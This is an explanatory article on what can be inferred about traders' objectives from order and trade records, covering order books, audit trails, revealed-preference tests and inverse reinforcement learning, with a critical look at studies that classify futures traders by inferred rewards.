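# Inferring an Agent's Objectives from Its Transaction Record

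## What a transaction record contains and what counts as an objective

A transaction record is the time-stamped list of orders, changes, cancellations and completed trades that an agent leaves in a market. The agent may be a person, a firm or a computer program. Regulators, exchanges, rival traders and academics study these records, and many hope to learn the agent's objective, which is what it was trying to bring about. In *Gaussian Process-Based Algorithmic Trading Strategy Identification*, Yang, Qiao and colleagues said a key question is how far one can understand individual traders by observing their trading actions.

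Inferring an agent's objective is hardest for an outside observer, who has only the transaction record and general market data. Any other evidence of why the agent acted, such as program code, a client's instructions, chat messages or testimony, is inside evidence. The agent is a black box to the outside observer, who can see its inputs and outputs but not its inner workings. If the agent runs on a neural network, those workings include its model weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine the output for each input. How much of the agent's objective can an observer recover without inside evidence?

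### How an order book works

More than half of the world's financial markets match buyers and sellers through a limit order book, according to *Limit Order Books* (Gould, Porter and colleagues, 2010). Each order names a quantity and a price, which is the highest the buyer will pay or the lowest the seller will accept. If a new order meets the price of a waiting order on the other side, the exchange immediately matches them at the waiting order's price. Otherwise the new order waits in the book until somebody trades against it or it is cancelled, usually by its owner. The highest waiting buy price is the bid, the lowest waiting sell price is the ask (or offer), and the gap between them is the spread. Traders call an order that executes on arrival a market order and one that waits a limit order.

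*Empirical Limitations on High Frequency Trading Profitability* (2010) works through a snapshot of the order book for Microsoft shares. A buy order arrives for 2,000 shares at up to $24.08. Sellers are waiting with two lots of 500 shares at $24.069, one of 500 at $24.07 and one of 200 at $24.08. The order takes all four lots, 1,700 shares, and the other 300 stay in the book as a new bid at $24.08. The full record shows one order, four trades and a remainder, but somebody with only the list of trades sees four purchases and cannot tell that the buyer wanted more.

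Market makers post bids and offers at the same time and hope to earn the spread. They risk building up unwanted inventory, and they risk adverse selection, which means trading with people who know more than they do. A market maker who suspects that the price is about to drop has to pull her bids quickly, so she cancels often. *A time-dependent Markovian model of a limit order book* (2023) notes that cancellations make up a large fraction of all order-book activity, and *Survival Models for the Duration of Bid-Ask Spread Deviations* (2014) adds other ordinary reasons for them, such as chasing a moving price or looking for liquidity that the book does not display. A cancelled order on its own is therefore weak evidence of anything, even though spoofing, which means placing an order with the intent to cancel it before it trades, also produces cancelled orders.

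### Three grades of record

The least detailed record is the anonymous public feed. *Exploratory Trading* (Clark-Joseph, 2012) describes this feed for the E-mini, a heavily traded futures contract on the S&P 500 share index. It contains the price and size of each trade and every change in the total quantity waiting at each price, but does not identify the traders. A subscriber can see 500 contracts disappear from the bid and a sale follow a moment later, but cannot tell whether one account did both. Researchers can sometimes use statistical methods to link messages and recover part of a trader's sequence. Without some such link, they cannot assign an objective to any particular agent.

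A regulator's audit trail links orders to the accounts that placed them. The E-mini records that Yang and colleagues used give, for each message, the customer account, a trader identification number, the order number, the side, price and quantity, and a code for whether the message is a new order, a change, a cancellation or a trade. Clark-Joseph's results show how much the account labels matter. Among 41,778 accounts active over about six weeks in 2010, he identified 30 high-frequency traders. Eight of them made money overall on the orders with which they initiated trades but consistently lost money on the smallest of those orders. He explains the small orders as probes. A trader buys a little and watches whether sellers refill the order book. If they do not, the next wave of buying will probably move the price, so the trader places a larger order ahead of it. The data fit this explanation,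 because changes in the book after a trader's own small orders helped to explain that trader's profits on later, larger ones, but little or nothing about other traders' profits. An observer who saw only one of the small trades would have taken it for a mistake.

The main audit trail for US shares and listed options is the Consolidated Audit Trail. Exchanges and brokers report the origination, routing, modification, cancellation and execution of every order, and the system joins these events into one history per order. It took in 154 trillion events in 2024, according to the *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets. An older system, the "electronic blue sheets", covers only executed trades, so an investigator who relies on it cannot see the cancelled orders that a spoofing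 case depends on. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving an Amendment* (2026) removed the requirement to report customers' names, addresses and tax numbers to the Consolidated Audit Trail, but kept an anonymous identifier that follows each customer across brokers. Officials who want a customer's name now have to ask the broker.

In November 2026 the SEC proposed to take the system over from the 29 exchanges and associations responsible for it, while collecting substantially the same data. Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) also reports that the proposal would require most business clocks to stay within 50 milliseconds of federal time. Two firms' clocks could then differ by up to 100 milliseconds, which is long enough for a fast program to react. The record may therefore not show which of two events on different venues came first, and that order is needed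 to argue that a trader was responding to something.

The audit trail is also limited to shares and options. The E-mini messages go to a different regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission. If a fund sells shares and buys index futures against them, each set of files contains only one side of its position.

Public blockchains offer a third grade. On Ethereum anybody can read every completed transaction, along with the address that sent it. An address is a pseudonym, a string of characters that can stay the same from trade to trade, and one owner may control many. In principle an outsider could also see transactions before they complete, because they traditionally wait in a public pool, the mempool. But users increasingly send transactions by private routes, mostly to protect themselves from front-running, in which somebody trades ahead of a pending order to profit from its effect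 on the price. *Sandwiched and Silent* (Mancino and Rezzoli, 2025) found that the private share of all Ethereum transactions rose from about 32% in November 2024 to 50% in February 2025. *No Place to Hide* (Heimbach, Solmaz and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar shift on other blockchains, which increasingly rely on private routes or built-in protections to shield transactions. *Becoming Immutable* (2025) points out that the user's wallet software typically chooses the route, so a private route is not good evidence that the user wants secrecy.

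The larger gap in a blockchain record is activity that happens off the blockchain. *Measuring CEX-DEX Extracted Value and Searcher Profitability* (Wu, Sui and colleagues, 2025) studies traders who buy a token on a blockchain exchange and sell it on a conventional, centralised one where the price is higher. Only the purchase is public. Alone, it looks like a bet that the token will rise, although the trader plans to hold the token for seconds and has no view on its later price. Across 7.2 million such trades, the researchers had to assume when the missing sale took place. They priced each trade at the centralised exchange's quotes over a window of about ten seconds and chose, for each trader, the delay at which the trader's advantage peaked. Their estimate of $233.8 million in extracted value depends on that assumption, which is reasonable but can't be checked from the blockchain.

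All three grades lack the reasons behind an order. An audit trail begins when a broker receives or originates the order, and by then those reasons already exist. The trail omits the client's instruction to the broker, the research note the fund manager read that morning, and a loan that falls due on Friday.

### Ten thousand shares

Suppose an account sells 10,000 shares of a company at ten in the morning, and the price falls sharply by the close. At least five explanations fit these facts.

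| Explanation | Objective | Strategy | Belief | Intent behind the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Need for cash | Meet a payment due this week | Sell whatever sells easily | None about this share | Raise money |
| Hedge | Reduce the risk of a holding elsewhere | Sell in proportion to that holding | The two prices move together | Offset the risk |
| Forecast | Profit | Sell when public data point to a fall | The price will probably fall | Get out before the fall |
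| Inside information | Profit | Sell before the company's news comes out | The price will fall on news still secret | Get out before the fall |
| Pushing the price down | Profit on a bet against the share, held elsewhere | Sell enough to move the market | The sale itself will lower the price | Lower the price |

The objective is what the agent is trying to bring about, and the strategy is how it tries to do so. A belief is what the agent takes to be true, regardless of what it wants. Intent is a legal notion and is narrower than the other three. It is the agent's purpose in placing a particular order, judged as of the moment it placed the order.

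The forecaster and the insider both want profit and may enter identical orders. They differ in what they know and how they learned it, and the insider may go to prison because of that difference. The last seller also wants profit but has a different intent behind the order. *Market manipulation in a high-frequency context* (Verhulst, 2024) draws the same distinction for spoofing, where a genuine order differs from a spoof order in whether the trader meant it to trade. To establish that intent, investigators often need evidence beyond market data, such as chat logs.

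Seeing more of the record helps distinguish between the explanations in some of these pairs. An account that sells a similar amount before every tax deadline probably needs cash. A seller who splits the 10,000 shares into small orders over several hours to avoid disturbing the price is unlikely to be trying to push it down. But this sale alone isn't enough to distinguish the forecaster from the insider.

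### Objectives in mathematical form

To infer an objective by calculation, a researcher must first express it in a form a computer can search for. The usual framework is the Markov decision process, which models an agent making a series of choices as its circumstances change. Yang and colleagues built such a model for E-mini traders.

The state is a description of the agent's circumstances at one moment. Theirs has five parts: the balance between buy and sell orders at four levels of the book, and the trader's own inventory. Each part can be high, neutral or low, which gives 3⁵ = 243 states. An action is something the agent can do in a state. They allow 22, made up of placing or cancelling a limit order in any of ten price bands and of buying or selling at the market. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. The reward function gives a number to each state and action,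 high for what the agent wants and low for what it would rather avoid. The discount factor, written γ and lying between 0 and 1, sets how much a later reward counts against an immediate one. In the model the agent picks the policy with the highest expected total

V = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ],

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on, and E stands for the average over everything that might happen.

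For example, a market maker might hold 300 shares more than she wants. She can sell them now at the bid, $20.00, or offer them at $20.04 and wait for a buyer, whom she expects two steps later. Her reward is her profit measured against today's bid, minus a $5 charge for each step she carries the surplus, which represents her dislike of the risk. Waiting earns 300 × $0.04 = $12 and costs 2 × $5 = $10, so with a discount factor of 1, she waits.

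If she is more averse to risk, so that the charge is $7 instead of $5, waiting costs $14 for a gain of $12, and she sells at once. If the charge stays at $5 but she is less patient, with a discount factor of 0.8, the $12 counts as 0.8 × 0.8 × $12 = $7.68 and the two charges count as $5 and $4, or $9 in total, so she sells at once. If both numbers keep their original values but she is more pessimistic and believes the price will fall by a cent before the buyer comes, she expects to gain $9 at a cost of $10, and again she sells at once. The line in the record is the same in all three cases, 300 shares sold at $20.00.

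The everyday terms correspond fairly well to parts of the model. A strategy is a policy. The objective is the reward function, together with the discount factor if one counts patience as part of what an agent wants. Beliefs are represented by the probabilities the agent assigns to what follows each action. Intent has no separate symbol. The model fits real data less well, because an observer can calculate a trader's inventory only from the trades in the record. If she holds an offsetting position on another market, the model treats her as exposed when she is hedged, and the error carries over into any reward function fitted to her behaviour.

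### Four views

People who draw conclusions from such records disagree about what the records can support. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, the estimation of reward functions from observed behaviour, hold that an agent's choices reveal its objective if we can assume it pursues that objective reasonably well. Theorists of identifiability, who study whether data can single out one answer, reply that many reward functions fit the same record and that collecting more of the same data does not necessarily narrow them down. A third position, from market surveillance, is that supervisors should test conduct against a standard without deciding what the objective was. Lawyers who work with the rules on manipulation tend to hold that whoever alleges intent must prove it from inside evidence.

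The four views lead to the same conclusion on many routine trades. They differ on what a trader knew, which of two objectives explains the same trades, and whether an objective inferred under one set of conditions predicts behaviour under another. This last question also matters for AI trading agents whose weights outsiders cannot inspect.

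## The view that choices reveal objectives

In 1938 the American economist Paul Samuelson proposed studying what people want by looking only at what they buy. If a shopper picks one basket of goods when another would have cost her no more, she reveals that she likes the first at least as much. Economists call this revealed preference. An outside observer can use it with only a list of prices and purchases. Many economists still work this way. According to Rawat's *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), they focus on recovering preferences from data and obtain the best policy as a by-product.

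### When purchases contradict each other

Suppose rice costs $1 a bag and beans cost $2. A shopper buys one bag of rice and two of beans for $5, when she could have bought two bags of rice and one of beans for $4. The next week rice costs $2 and beans cost $1, and she buys two bags of rice and one of beans. She again pays $5, and the basket she bought the first week would have cost $4.

A utility function gives each basket a number, higher for baskets the shopper likes better. If she prefers more food to less, no utility function fits both purchases. In the first week she could have taken the rice-heavy basket and spent the spare dollar on more of something, so she must value the bean-heavy basket strictly more. By the same reasoning, her second purchase implies that she values the rice-heavy basket strictly more. Without the assumption that more is better, a constant utility function, which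 rates all baskets equally, would fit any purchases, as Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) point out in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*.

Contradictions can also run through longer chains, where she picks A over B, B over C and C over A. If pₜ denotes the prices at purchase t and xₜ the basket she bought, then a basket x would have cost pₜ·x at those prices. She reveals a preference for xₜ over xₛ if pₜ·xₛ ≤ pₜ·xₜ, and a strict preference if xₛ was cheaper. The generalized axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, forbids any chain of revealed preferences that leads from a basket back to itself and contains a strict preference.

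Anybody who maximises an increasing utility function obeys GARP. In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved the converse, which is more surprising. If a finite list of purchases satisfies GARP, then some continuous, increasing and concave utility function makes every purchase on the list the best she could afford. (Concave means, roughly, that extra units add less and less.) The theorem also contains a recipe for finding one. Look for a number uₜ and a positive weight wₜ for each purchase such that, for every pair of purchases,

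uₛ ≤ uₜ + wₜ pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ).

Ordinary software can solve these linear inequalities or show that they have no solution. If a solution exists, the function U(x) = minₜ [uₜ + wₜ pₜ·(x − xₜ)] fits the whole list.

Suppose the shopper had instead bought more of whichever food was cheaper, with two bags of rice and one of beans in the first week and the reverse in the second. Each week, the basket she bought would have cost $4 and the other $5, so neither purchase reveals a preference between the two baskets and the list passes. Setting each uₜ to 4 and each wₜ to 1 solves the inequalities. For a bags of rice and b of beans, the recipe then gives a U equal to the smaller of a + 2b and 2a + b. This function predicts that she will buy equal amounts when the prices are equal.

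Another function, the product a × b, fits the same two purchases and also predicts equal amounts at equal prices. But if rice costs $1, beans cost $3 and she has $6 to spend, the product predicts three bags of rice and one of beans, while Afriat's function predicts six bags of rice. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, therefore keeps the whole set of utility functions that fit and derives a range of predictions from it. He applies the method to an adversary's radar. A drone varies its movements, which serve as prices, and the observer records how the radar responds. If the responses pass Afriat's test, the observer can treat the radar as maximising a utility function and estimate that function without seeing the radar's software.

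### Measuring the size of a contradiction

Real purchases often violate GARP, and a pass-or-fail test does not distinguish a violation of a few cents from complete inconsistency. Afriat's efficiency index measures how severe the violations are. For a number e between 0 and 1, a purchase counts as revealing a preference only if the other basket would have cost at most e times what the shopper spent. Lowering e discards comparisons in which the two baskets cost nearly the same. The index is the upper limit of the values of e at which no contradictions remain.

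In the rice and beans example, she spent $5 each week, and the other basket cost $4. If e is 0.9, the threshold is $4.50, the other basket costs less than that in both weeks, and the contradiction remains. If e is 0.8, the threshold is exactly $4, so neither preference is strict and the chain no longer violates the axiom. Any e above 0.8 brings the violation back, so the index is 4/5 = 0.8. Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability*, interpret a score below 1 as waste, meaning that the buyer spends more than she needs to reach her utility targets. Here the waste is up to a fifth of her spending.

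Researchers have run such tests on AI systems, which requires only the systems' answers, not their weights. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which Chen and colleagues asked GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model, to divide budgets in tasks about risk, time, social preferences and food. Its average index exceeded 0.997 in all four, better than human subjects in comparable experiments. These scores are less impressive than they look because each task had only two goods and a fairly small number of budgets, which left few chances for contradiction. *Revealed Rationality* also cites a 2025 finding by Wen that assigning a model a role such as "economist" substantially reduces its consistency, and an outside observer usually cannot see such instructions.

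Language models also give different answers to the same question, so some researchers test a looser condition, that each answer maximises a utility function drawn at random from a fixed collection. *Alternative Computational Formulations for Testing Discrete-Choice Random Utility Models* (2026) applied this test to two recent models, which chose from 8,807 menus drawn from a set of 18 Apple Watches. DeepSeek V4 Flash departed less from the condition than GPT-6 Luna. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that all the models it studied preferred more to less and that their choices were highly transitive, so a model that picked A over B and B over C would usually pick A over C. The models were less good at ignoring economically irrelevant features. On this evidence, language models are often consistent enough for an observer to fit a utility function, but the function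 may depend on the wording of the request.

### Applying the test to traders

Purchases of shares are harder to interpret than purchases of rice. Rice is as filling at $2 as at $1, but a trader may take a rising share price as good news about the company and buy more because of it. Her purchases could then violate the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) even though she wanted profit throughout. The violation would reflect a change in her beliefs, so the observer would have to model those beliefs before drawing conclusions about her objective.

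Extra assumptions can also make the test stricter. Dziewulski and colleagues give an example with two equally likely outcomes, adapted here to a market. Contract A pays $10 if interest rates rise, contract B pays $10 if they do not, and each event has a probability of one half. A costs $2 and B costs $1. A trader buys one A. GARP tests for inconsistency between purchases, so a single purchase always passes. But for the same $2 she could have bought two Bs and had the same chance of receiving $20. Nobody who prefers more money at the same odds would buy A. The observer can conclude that she thinks a rise is more likely than not, or that she holds something else that would lose value if rates rose, or that she isn't maximising money. The purchase alone doesn't show which of these is true.

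### From single choices to sequences

A trader's choices are also linked to each other. If she sells today, she carries less inventory tomorrow, and she may accept a poor price now to avoid a worse position later. AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) notes that work on revealed preference typically treats each choice as a separate problem. Inverse reinforcement learning instead fits a reward function to the whole sequence of choices. The computer scientist Stuart Russell posed this problem in 1998, and *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gave the first algorithms for it.

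The derivation assumes that the observer knows the agent's full policy and that this policy is optimal. The observer also knows the discount factor γ and, for each action a, a table Pₐ of the probabilities of moving from any state to any other. The actions are numbered separately in each state so that action 1 is always the one the agent takes. Let R be the list of unknown rewards, one for each state. The derivation has three steps.

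1. The value V of a state is its own reward plus the discounted value of wherever the agent goes next, so V = R + γP₁V. Solving for V gives V = (I − γP₁)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1.
2. The policy is optimal exactly when no other action would lead, on average, to more valuable states. In symbols, P₁V ≥ PₐV for every other action a.
3. Substituting the expression for V gives (P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0, with one inequality for each state and each alternative action.

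R is the only unknown in the last line, and it enters linearly, so the policy is optimal for exactly those reward functions that satisfy the inequalities.

Suppose a trader has two states, "flat" (no inventory) and "surplus". From either state, she chooses to be flat at the next step, although she could choose to have a surplus. Since she will be flat next step either way, the two states differ in value only by their current reward, and the inequalities reduce to R(flat) ≥ R(surplus). The observer learns from her behaviour that she likes carrying a surplus no better than being flat.

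Many pairs of numbers satisfy this, including zero for both, which would mean that she doesn't care. Ng and Russell needed a rule for choosing among them. Theirs prefers the reward function under which the agent's action beats the next-best action by the widest margin, added up over all states. It also subtracts a penalty, λ times the total size of the rewards, and caps each reward so that the margins cannot grow without limit. In the trader's case, with a cap of 1, a computer would maximise

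2 × [R(flat) − R(surplus)] − λ × [|R(flat)| + |R(surplus)|].

With λ = 1, the inferred rewards are +1 for being flat and −1 for carrying a surplus. With λ = 3, the penalty outweighs the margin and both rewards are zero. Her behaviour determines which of the two states can have the higher reward, but the sizes of the rewards depend on the analyst's cap and penalty.

A transaction record contains a finite run of choices, not a full policy. Ng and Russell's third algorithm handles this case. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features the analyst picks, such as profit and inventory, and searches for weights under which the observed run scores better than a set of rival policies. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, the algorithm then computes the best policy for those weights, adds it to the rivals and searches again. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship learning*,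 developed a related method that looks for a policy with the same feature totals as the expert's, but they could not guarantee that it would recover the expert's true reward function. This limitation hardly matters for building a robot that performs as well as its teacher, but it matters more to an observer who wants to know the teacher's objective.

### Allowing for mistakes

Suppose now that when the trader's inventory is high, she sells in 88% of cases and holds in the other 12%. A perfect optimiser would do this only if selling and holding were equally good, so under Ng and Russell's assumption the observer must conclude that she is indifferent. It seems more likely that she usually prefers to sell and sometimes makes a mistake.

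The noisy-choice model, which researchers also call Boltzmann rationality, makes room for such errors. Let Q(s, a) be the long-run value of taking action a in state s, counting the reward now and the discounted rewards that follow. The probability of each action rises exponentially with its value:

probability of a in state s = exp(βQ(s, a)) ÷ the sum of exp(βQ(s, a′)) over all available actions a′.

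The rationality parameter β measures how reliably the agent picks the better action. At zero it chooses at random, and as β grows it approaches perfect optimisation. With two actions, the ratio of the probabilities depends only on β times the difference in value. The trader's ratio is 0.88 ÷ 0.12 ≈ 7.3, and the natural logarithm of 7.3 is about 2. Therefore

β × [Q(sell) − Q(hold)] ≈ 2.

The 12% of "mistakes" are useful because their frequency measures how strongly she prefers to sell. If she sold 95% of the time, the product would be about 3, and if she sold 50% of the time, it would be zero.

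An observer can infer only the product of β and the value gap from the record. A careful trader with a mild preference and an erratic trader with a strong one would both sell 88% of the time. To separate β from the gap, the observer needs something whose worth to the trader is already known. Suppose the exchange on rare occasions adds a $5 fee to selling at that moment, and the trader then sells only 73% of the time. The fee has lowered the product from 2 to about 1. If she cares about fees dollar for dollar, β is 1 ÷ 5 = 0.2 per dollar, and the usual gap is 2 ÷ 0.2 = $10.

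The exponential formula follows from a principle for reasoning with incomplete information. Of all the probability distributions that match what the observer has seen, the observer chooses the one with the highest entropy, which is the most random and requires the fewest assumptions. For example, an observer might know only that a trader who can sell one lot, hold or buy one lot at each step reduces her inventory by half a lot per step on average. Selling half the time and holding the other half would match this average, but it would also imply that she never buys, which the observer has no reason to assume. In the highest-entropy distribution, she sells about 62% of the time, holds 27% and buys 12% (with rounding). These probabilities have exactly the exponential form, with each lot she sheds adding about 0.83 to βQ.

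Ziebart and colleagues applied this principle to inverse reinforcement learning in 2008. Their maximum-entropy method finds the most random model of behaviour that still matches the observed feature totals. A later version, maximum causal entropy, lets each action depend only on what the agent could have seen by then, which suits a market where nobody knows the next price. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) called this version the most popular formulation in the field.

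Ramachandran and Amir proposed a Bayesian version in 2007 that produces a probability for each candidate reward function instead of a single best guess. Suppose that under one candidate the trader dislikes inventory and sells 88% of the time, and under another she doesn't mind inventory and sells 50% of the time. If she sells in nine of ten trades, the first candidate makes that sequence about 39 times as probable as the second. An observer who began with even odds would then be about 97% sure that she dislikes inventory, provided that one of the two candidates is right.

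### What the observer must already know

The observer needs more than the trader's choices to get from the $10 gap to a reward function. In the earlier example, the market maker with 300 surplus shares can sell at $20.00 or offer the shares at $20.04 and wait. The observer treats "hold" as leaving the offer in the book, and again assumes that she expects a buyer in two steps and doesn't discount the future. Waiting then earns her $12, minus an unknown charge c for each step she carries the risk. If her selling rate implies that selling at once is worth $10 more to her than waiting, then 2c − $12 = $10, and c, which measures her dislike of the risk, is $11 a step.

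That figure depends on the transitions, the probabilities of what follows each action. If she expects to wait four steps, then 4c − $12 = $10 and the charge is only $5.50. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows that an observer can, in principle, learn the transitions by counting. A noisy agent eventually tries every action in every state it can reach, so a long enough record shows how often each action led to each result. Here, an observer could measure how long past offers at four cents above the bid took to trade. But the trader acted on the wait she expected, so if she was too pessimistic, the observed waits will give the wrong charge.

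The analyst must also describe the states as the trader saw them, which is hard if she has hedges outside the record. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, the analyst chooses the features too. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) lists sensitivity to such prior knowledge among the main difficulties of the field. If the analyst leaves out a feature that the trader cares about, the method has to explain her choices using the remaining features.

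Finally, the observer needs the right behavioural model. The noisy-choice model assumes that errors are random and that those that lose more reward are rarer. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) report that this model explains human behaviour better on various data sets, but warn that people also make systematic errors, and that repeated errors distort the inference. If a program sells at the end of every hour for no good reason, the method will infer a reward for selling then. In *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Halperin, Kolm and Ritter (2025) consider it hardly appropriate to assume near-optimal behaviour in finance, because investors can define optimal only relative to some benchmark. They still recommend inverse reinforcement learning for finance, with further assumptions to select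 among reward functions. Those assumptions are needed because, as Cao and colleagues prove, many reward functions can produce the same noisy policy even when the observer knows everything else.

### Why not simply list the habits?

An observer could avoid most of these assumptions by recording only what the trader does in each state. That record may be enough to predict her next move in familiar conditions. Supporters of inverse reinforcement learning think a reward function is still worth inferring, for two reasons.

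First, a reward function is a compact way to describe a trader. Yang and colleagues' E-mini model has 243 states and 22 actions. A complete list of a noisy trader's habits would need 21 probabilities for each state, or 5,103 in all, and many of the states might rarely occur in the record. A reward function with one weight for each of the five parts of the state needs only five numbers, and it covers the rare states too. Arora and Doshi describe an early success in which researchers learned an expert helicopter operator's preferences over 24 features and used them to teach a remote-controlled helicopter advanced manoeuvres.

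The other reason is that a reward function should carry over to new conditions. Cao and colleagues connect this to the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 argument that people's decision rules change when government policy changes, so forecasts that extrapolate the old rules will fail. A forecaster needs to know what people were trying to achieve, and can then work out what they will do under the new policy.

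Suppose that the spread widens and the market maker can now offer her 300 shares at $20.10. The list of habits still predicts that she will sell at once 88% of the time. Under the reward function, waiting two steps now earns $30 and costs $22, so it is worth $8 more than selling at once. With β at 0.2 per dollar, the reward function predicts that she will sell at once only about 17% of the time. A few dozen observations would be enough to decide between the two forecasts.

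The forecast does not require the observer to have split the waiting cost correctly. An observer who assumed four steps at $5.50 each, instead of the correct two at $11, would also put the total at $22 and arrive at 17%. The two observers would still agree if the wider spread drove buyers away and doubled the wait. One would expect four steps at $11 and the other eight at $5.50, so both would put the cost of waiting at $44 and predict that she sells at once about 94% of the time. The split matters if an announcement tells everyone that the next buyer will arrive in exactly four steps. The observer who assumed $11 a step would then predict 94%, while the one who assumed $5.50 would predict 17%.

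Abbeel and Ng wrote that all of reinforcement learning is based on the presupposition that the reward function is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". This is close to true by construction for a robot whose designers wrote the reward function, but for a trader it is a hypothesis about how she makes decisions. An observer can test it by fitting a reward function to her trades in one market and checking how well it predicts her trades in another.

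## Objectives recovered from trading data

Researchers have fitted reward functions to trading data since at least 2012, and most of them wanted to sort traders into types. This is easier than recovering an objective. If an algorithm turns each day of an account's trading into a list of numbers, those numbers can identify the account as long as they stay similar from day to day and differ from those of other accounts, even if they don't describe what the trader wants.

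A model that omits a trader's hedges on another market will misestimate her appetite for risk, but the error will be the same every day, so it helps to identify her. To test whether the model has recovered her objective, a researcher needs a true reward function to compare with the inferred one, or at least a forecast that would fail if the inferred one were wrong.

For some purposes, a recovered objective only needs to identify an agent's strategy. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Strategy Identification* (2021) gives the example of a combat game, in which a player who recognises an overly aggressive opponent can set a trap. Identifying the strategy is also enough for an exchange that only wants to know which accounts are market makers.

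### Sorting simulated traders

Yang, Paddrik and colleagues (2012), in *Behavior based learning in identifying High Frequency Trading strategies*, used a simulated E-mini futures market. Their model had three state variables: the balance between buy and sell orders at the best prices, the same balance at the third-best prices, and the trader's own position. They assumed every trader had one best action in each state, inferred rewards with Ng and Russell's linear method, and sorted the traders by those rewards. They distinguished high-frequency traders from traders using other strategies with more than 90% accuracy, and also separated traders using a spoofing strategy from other fast traders.

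The researchers ran the simulation themselves, so they knew each trader's type and could count classification errors. They may not have had true reward functions to compare with the inferred ones. In a later paper, Yang and colleagues describe the simulated policies as coming from a probability distribution. A program that draws its actions from a fixed distribution shows consistent patterns but has no objective. The linear method would still assign it a reward function, and that function could identify its type. The method could therefore classify traders with high accuracy even when they have no objectives to recover.

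### Identifying real accounts

In *Algorithmic trading behavior identification using reward learning method* (2014), Yang, Qiao and colleagues moved to real E-mini audit-trail data. Yang and colleagues published a fuller study in 2015. Real traders caused two difficulties. A trader encounters only some of the model's 243 states in a couple of hours, and she takes different actions when the same state recurs. In one example state, the most common action made up 26% of the total and the next most common 23%.

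The linear method assumes a single best action per state, so it works poorly when a trader takes different actions in the same state. The researchers compared it with a Gaussian-process method, which treats the actions a trader often takes in a state as preferred to the rest. The Gaussian-process method also assumes that similar states have similar rewards, so it can estimate rewards for states the trader never reached.

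About 10,000 accounts traded E-mini futures on a typical day. The researchers chose the ten with the highest volume and divided each account's trading into four two-hour windows a day, giving 80 windows per account over four weeks. They fitted a reward function to each window. Taking the accounts in pairs, they then trained a support vector machine, a standard method for separating two groups, to identify which account a reward function came from. They used 60 randomly chosen windows for training and the remaining 20 for testing, and repeated this 100 times.

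Guessing would be right half the time. The linear rewards gave an average accuracy of 60.4%, and the Gaussian-process rewards gave 96.5%. Even for the pair that was hardest to tell apart, the Gaussian-process method reached 80%. (The paper's conclusion puts the improvement at 6%, which is probably a slip.)

These accuracies are probably too high, because the windows overlap. Each morning's two windows share an hour of trading, and so do each afternoon's. If the researchers split the windows at random, about three quarters of the test windows have their overlapping partner in the training set, so half of the trading in them was also in the training data. Training on the first three weeks and testing on the fourth would have avoided this. The overlap affected both methods, so it can't fully explain the gap between them, but it may have helped the Gaussian-process method more. That method keeps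 a reward for every combination of state and action, while the linear one keeps a single reward per state, and the extra detail may have made repeated trading easier to recognise.

The test also lacks a comparison with a classifier that received counts of the actions each trader took in each state. The inferred rewards depend on those actions, so such a classifier might have identified the accounts just as well. The 96.5% therefore shows that these ten traders behaved in distinctive ways, but not that inferring rewards helped to tell them apart.

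### Comparisons without true labels

In another experiment, Yang and colleagues did compare their method with simpler rules, which the economist Andrei Kirilenko and colleagues had proposed in 2011. These rules classify accounts by daily volume and inventory. For example, an account with high volume and low inventory counts as a high-frequency trader, and one that fits none of the other categories counts as opportunistic. Over the four weeks, the rules consistently gave the same type to only 40% of the ten largest accounts.

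The researchers grouped all 800 reward functions by similarity. They used the old rules to label each group by majority vote as high-frequency (2 points), opportunistic (1) or intermediary (0), then averaged the points over each account's windows. With the Gaussian-process rewards, accounts 1, 2 and 5 fell below a cut-off of 1.75 and counted as opportunistic. With the linear rewards, only accounts 1 and 2 did. The old rules misclassified account 2. In another sample of ten accounts, both reward methods classified every account correctly, while the old rules misclassified one.

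"Correctly" here means in agreement with the researchers' own judgement. They state that they had no true labels, and they classified each account by looking at a plot of its daily volume against its closing position, the same kinds of statistics that the rules use. The experiment therefore shows that the reward method matches a human reading of volume and inventory slightly better than fixed thresholds do, by one account in ten, but it provides no evidence about what any of the traders wanted.

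The researchers set out to classify traders. They call their model "a surrogate for the decision making process" and use the rewards only as features for sorting. But they argue that the rewards are more informative and robust than summary statistics, because the method attempts to learn traders' "underlying value propositions". Yang, Scherer and Beling offer this claim only as a conjecture in *Behavior Based Algorithmic Trading Strategy Identification*, Yang's doctoral dissertation. The 2015 paper goes further and concludes that the same cut-off would work in different market conditions, because reward functions transfer. Its evidence is that the cut-off worked for the other ten accounts, which came from the same market and apparently the same month.

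Yang and colleagues also describe a possible test of whether they had recovered objectives. A regulator could use the inferred rewards to simulate trading in a stressed market. If the real accounts later behaved the same way in a real crisis, that would be good evidence that the inferred rewards were correct. They left this experiment to future work.

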